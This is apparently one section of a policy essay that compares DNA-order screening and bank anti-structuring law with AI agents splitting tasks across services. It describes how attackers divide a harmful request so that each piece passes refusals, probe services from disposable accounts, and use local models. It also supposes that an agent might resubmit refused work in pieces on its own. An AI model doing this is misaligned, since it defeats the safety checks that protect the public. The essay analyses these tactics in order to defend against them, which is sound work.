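DNA suppliers and banks dealt with split requests long before AI services did. A customer who wants dangerous genetic material can order parts of it from several companies, and someone who wants to hide a large sum of cash can spread it across several banks. Each company then handles one ordinary transaction. DNA suppliers and banks both check their customers and have ways to warn others in their own industry, and the law punishes people who split deposits to avoid notice.

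### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Laboratories order custom-made DNA online for research and medicine. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide from the US think tank IFP (2026), counts roughly 200 companies that make genes to order, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. A laboratory may use several suppliers for ordinary reasons, such as price or delivery time. Suppliers keep orders confidential because an order can reveal unpublished research, so a supplier normally doesn't know what a customer has bought elsewhere.

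Order screening compares the requested DNA with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who is buying and why. In its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (DSIT, 2024), the British government asks suppliers to obtain a name, an address and a statement of purpose, plus further evidence such as a publication history or the name of the institution's biosafety officer. The US supplier Twist Bioscience checks both that the institution is legitimate and that the individual is who they claim to be, according to Diggans in *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (2025).

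In 2023, a team at MIT tested these checks by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of them shipped. According to UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, the team concluded that nearly all the screening practices then in use had failed. Many suppliers did not recognise what they were selling, and none could see what the others were supplying, so better screening of single orders would have fixed only part of the problem. IFP says that experts hotly debated the method of a 2025 study on such shipments, but that several unpublished studies support the view that screening is inadequate.

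### American and British rules on split orders

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. From October 2026, it would also have required suppliers to check whether one customer's orders, even if placed at different times, could be combined into something dangerous, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

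The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening services that NIST has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

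The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Esvelt welcomed it but warned that a customer could still spread an order over several suppliers, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, a Senate bill, S. 3741, would require suppliers to detect orders split across companies without exposing customers' private information. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had proposed a federal database or a shared reporting platform for the same purpose.

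Britain's voluntary guidance encourages suppliers to screen all of one user's orders together. For orders split among suppliers, it only invites companies and researchers to develop detection methods that respect data protection and intellectual property. Ministers are considering legislation on screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

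National rules can also affect suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Large buyers of agents' services could put similar pressure on operators.

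### Four deposits of 9,000 dollars

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. If a bank knows that one person has made several cash deposits on the same day, it must add them together. It doesn't have to find out about deposits at other banks.

Suppose someone splits a 36,000 dollar cash deposit among four banks on one day. The last column gives invented figures for how many similar deposits each bank receives daily, mostly from shops and restaurants.

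| | Cash deposited | Report required? | Deposits of 8,000 to 10,000 dollars that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | $9,000 | No | 210 |
| Second bank | $9,000 | No | 180 |
| Third bank | $9,000 | No | 150 |
| Fourth bank | $9,000 | No | 160 |
| All four | $36,000 | Nobody has to report the total | 700 |

The total is 3.6 times the threshold, but the first bank sees only one of 210 similar deposits. If the banks compared names and amounts, they would find the pattern by adding up the deposits.

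Dividing cash transactions to avoid the report, known as structuring, has been a federal crime since 1986, even if the money doesn't come from a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large casino debt had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under 10,000 dollars each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the person was trying to avoid the report. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

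The law also protects a bank that reports a suspicious customer to FinCEN if the customer sues over the report. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks that register with FinCEN tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, without being liable for doing so.

This sharing is voluntary and starts when a bank suspects something. In the example above, no bank has a reason to contact the others, so section 314(b) might not help. It would help more if the customer returned to one bank every week with another 9,000 dollars and an employee became suspicious.

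### False alarms and seized savings

Banks that look for suspicious patterns seem to examine many harmless customers for each one they report. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 US banks in 2018. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of alerts led to no report. They spent about 2.4 billion dollars on this and related compliance work. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports, though a report that nobody follows up immediately may still help an investigation years later.

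The structuring offence has also hurt innocent people. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than 10,000 dollars at a time. In 2013 the tax authorities seized nearly 33,000 dollars from her account without charging her with a crime. More than a year later, after she challenged the seizure in court, they agreed to return the money.

Her case was not unusual. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration sampled 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Since 2019, the law has let the tax authorities seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

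### An offence of splitting tasks

Lawmakers could similarly make it a crime to divide a task among agents in order to get past a safety check. Prosecutors could then bring charges when they could prove the evasion but not what the person planned to do with the results.

Intent would be hard to prove. A series of deposits just below 10,000 dollars is itself evidence of intent, because the depositor has an obvious reason to stay under the limit. Tasks have no comparable limit, and honest agents split them too, so the pattern of requests would be weak evidence of the principal's purpose.

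The first agent's records might reveal more. If a principal told it to word each piece so that no company would refuse, that instruction would be strong evidence. So would a log showing that the principal ordered the agent to split the task after a company refused the whole of it. But a principal who runs the first agent on a private computer can delete these records.

The agent might also split the task without being told to. For example, if a company refuses a request, the agent might keep trying to finish its job by dividing the request and sending the pieces elsewhere. A law that required intent would not apply to a principal who knew nothing about this. Lawmakers would need a separate rule for operators, such as a duty to stop their agents from resubmitting refused work in pieces.

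The experience with bank deposits suggests that such an offence should be narrow. A company may split a task to protect its trade secrets, and an operator may do so to keep a family's letters private. Neither would be guilty if the offence required an intent to cause serious harm. But prosecutors could often already charge those who did intend such harm with attempting or conspiring to commit the harmful act, so the offence would add little. It also would not help C's agent recognise a harmful piece.

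### Verifying the customer behind the agent

Customer verification is easier to apply to agents, because a service can check a customer's identity even if it can't judge the request. Since 2025, for example, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its models.

In a chain, however, C's customer is B. The British DNA guidance deals with a similar problem by distinguishing the customer who places an order from the person who originated it and the person who will use the product. A company that resells DNA should also verify its own customers. Similarly, a bank that reports a large cash deposit has to name the person the depositor was acting for.

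B could take the reseller's role and verify A, while A would verify the woman. B's agent could then send C's agent a signed statement that a verified person was behind the job, without revealing her name. C would have to trust B's checks, just as a US laboratory will rely on the government's certification of its DNA supplier. This could work among companies that accept common rules. On the open market, B might be a dishonest company with a new wallet, so C would have little reason to believe its statement.

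The cost depends on how often companies repeat the check. IFP cites a study in which checking a DNA customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. If C checks B once and then does a hundred jobs for it, the AI-assisted check costs about a cent per job. But if C checks every new principal, the check could cost more than a small job is worth. The agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of 70 cents in total.

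C could save money by checking only the principals behind risky jobs. DNA suppliers already do something similar under the British guidance, which calls for further investigation when an order contains a sequence of concern. But C would have to recognise which jobs are risky, and an attacker splits a task to make each piece look safe. C could instead decide whom to check based on the permissions each job needs. A job that lets C's agent delete files could require a verified principal, while a job that only reads a public web page would not.

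IFP argues that screening can deter attackers even if some suppliers don't do it. It compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. In IFP's model of DNA suppliers, screening achieves almost nothing until more than 50–60% of suppliers do it, after which the benefits rise quickly. IFP therefore wants at least 80% of suppliers to screen. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions about how attackers behave.

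This argument depends on secrecy that is hard to maintain. IFP advises against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, since it would also show malicious buyers which ones to avoid. But the US health department will publish a list of certified suppliers under the new policy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need such a list to follow the rules.

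Deterrence would probably be weaker for AI agents. A DNA supplier ships a physical product to an address and may keep a record of the order for years, so a failed attempt is risky. An attacker can send a request to an AI service from a disposable account, see immediately whether the service refuses, and try another. An attacker can also run a downloaded model, where no company screens the requests.

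A verified customer can still send each piece of a task to a different company, so verification doesn't reveal splitting unless the companies share what they know.

### What suppliers could pool

Banks and DNA suppliers have an advantage over AI services when they pool information. Banks can add up deposits and compare the total with $10,000. DNA suppliers can compare the parts of an order with known dangerous sequences, so they have some chance of noticing that parts belong together even if the customer used different names. Most tasks people give agents have neither an amount to add up nor a list of every harmful combination.

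Suppose four AI services each receive 1,000 requests a month for a different piece of a harmful program, and one attacker sent one of the requests to each. If the services pool the text of the requests but can't link customers, there are 1,000⁴, or a trillion, ways to choose one request from each service, and only one of those combinations is the attacker's. The mathematical limit on screening unlinkable accounts therefore applies to the pool as well. If the services shared a pseudonym for each verified customer, they could look for customers who had asked for all four pieces, and there might be only a few.

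DNA suppliers don't share complete records, which would be intrusive. Forty suppliers from ten countries belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to Diggans. They meet monthly to share news, good practice and "concerning experiences", and have a standard form for reporting suspicious orders. Like section 314(b), these arrangements help mainly when one company is already suspicious.

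Companies could also report to a central authority instead of each other. Banks report to FinCEN, which can combine their reports, and the new US policy will send flagged DNA orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, who work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security, want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police because they expect refusals and access controls to be insufficient (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). They say that advances in AI and DNA technology have already weakened current screening. But an authority receives only what companies flag, so it can't combine pieces that looked harmless to all of them.

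Some AI companies may be able to see more of a chain without sharing anything. If A, B and C all rent models from the same host, the host receives the text from all three agents. It could link the handoffs by matching messages one agent sends with messages another receives. But the host would have to compare its customers' confidential messages, and an attacker could avoid being traced this way by using agents whose models run on different hosts.

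### What AI companies share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for large AI developers. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying capabilities. The announcement didn't describe a shared list of suspicious customers, and the agreement left out most companies that only operate agents, like B and C.

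Developers also publish some of what they find, as Anthropic did in November 2025 when it reported the hacking campaign run through its coding agent. Other companies can learn from such reports how attackers split their work, but usually only after the attack.

A closer model for sharing customer data is Lantern, a programme that technology companies launched in 2023 to fight the sexual exploitation of children. Its members share signals such as email addresses and usernames linked to accounts that broke their rules. Each company then investigates and decides for itself how to respond. This works because someone who abuses children on one service may use the same email address on another, but an attacker who splits a task can create a new address for every account.

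Privacy is one objection to a similar programme for agents. People send AI services medical questions, legal problems and business secrets, and a warning that quoted their requests would expose these to other companies. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data and may share no more than necessary. The company could send a pseudonym and a short reason for the suspicion instead of the conversation, but this would make it harder for the receiving company to check whether the suspicion was justified.

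A false accusation would also spread. One mistaken block is a nuisance, but a business could fail if every major AI service refused it. Singapore has tried to limit this danger in banking. Since 2024, six large banks there have shared information about suspicious customers through a platform called COSMIC. They may share it only when a customer's behaviour shows certain warning signs, and they are not supposed to close an account because of that information alone. An AI service could follow the same rule and let customers explain themselves before it blocks them.

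Competition law raises another problem, because the companies sharing the information are rivals. If they agreed to refuse the same customers, they could be accused of an illegal boycott, especially if one of those customers was a start-up competing with them. Warnings could also reveal who a rival's customers are and how much they buy. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and a 2015 law explicitly protected companies that did this. Congress let the 2015 law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before temporarily restoring it. That law was written for technical signs of hacking, so it might not cover a suspicion that a customer is splitting up a biology question. Section 314(b) doesn't help because it applies only to financial institutions.

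Companies could reduce the risk by sending warnings through an independent body, leaving out prices and sales, and deciding separately whether to serve each customer.

Subcontracting would make false accusations harder to contain. If one of B's customers were a thief and C warned other companies about B's account, those companies might all stop working for B, which would hurt B's honest customers. C could warn them about the thief alone if B passed on a separate pseudonym for each principal.
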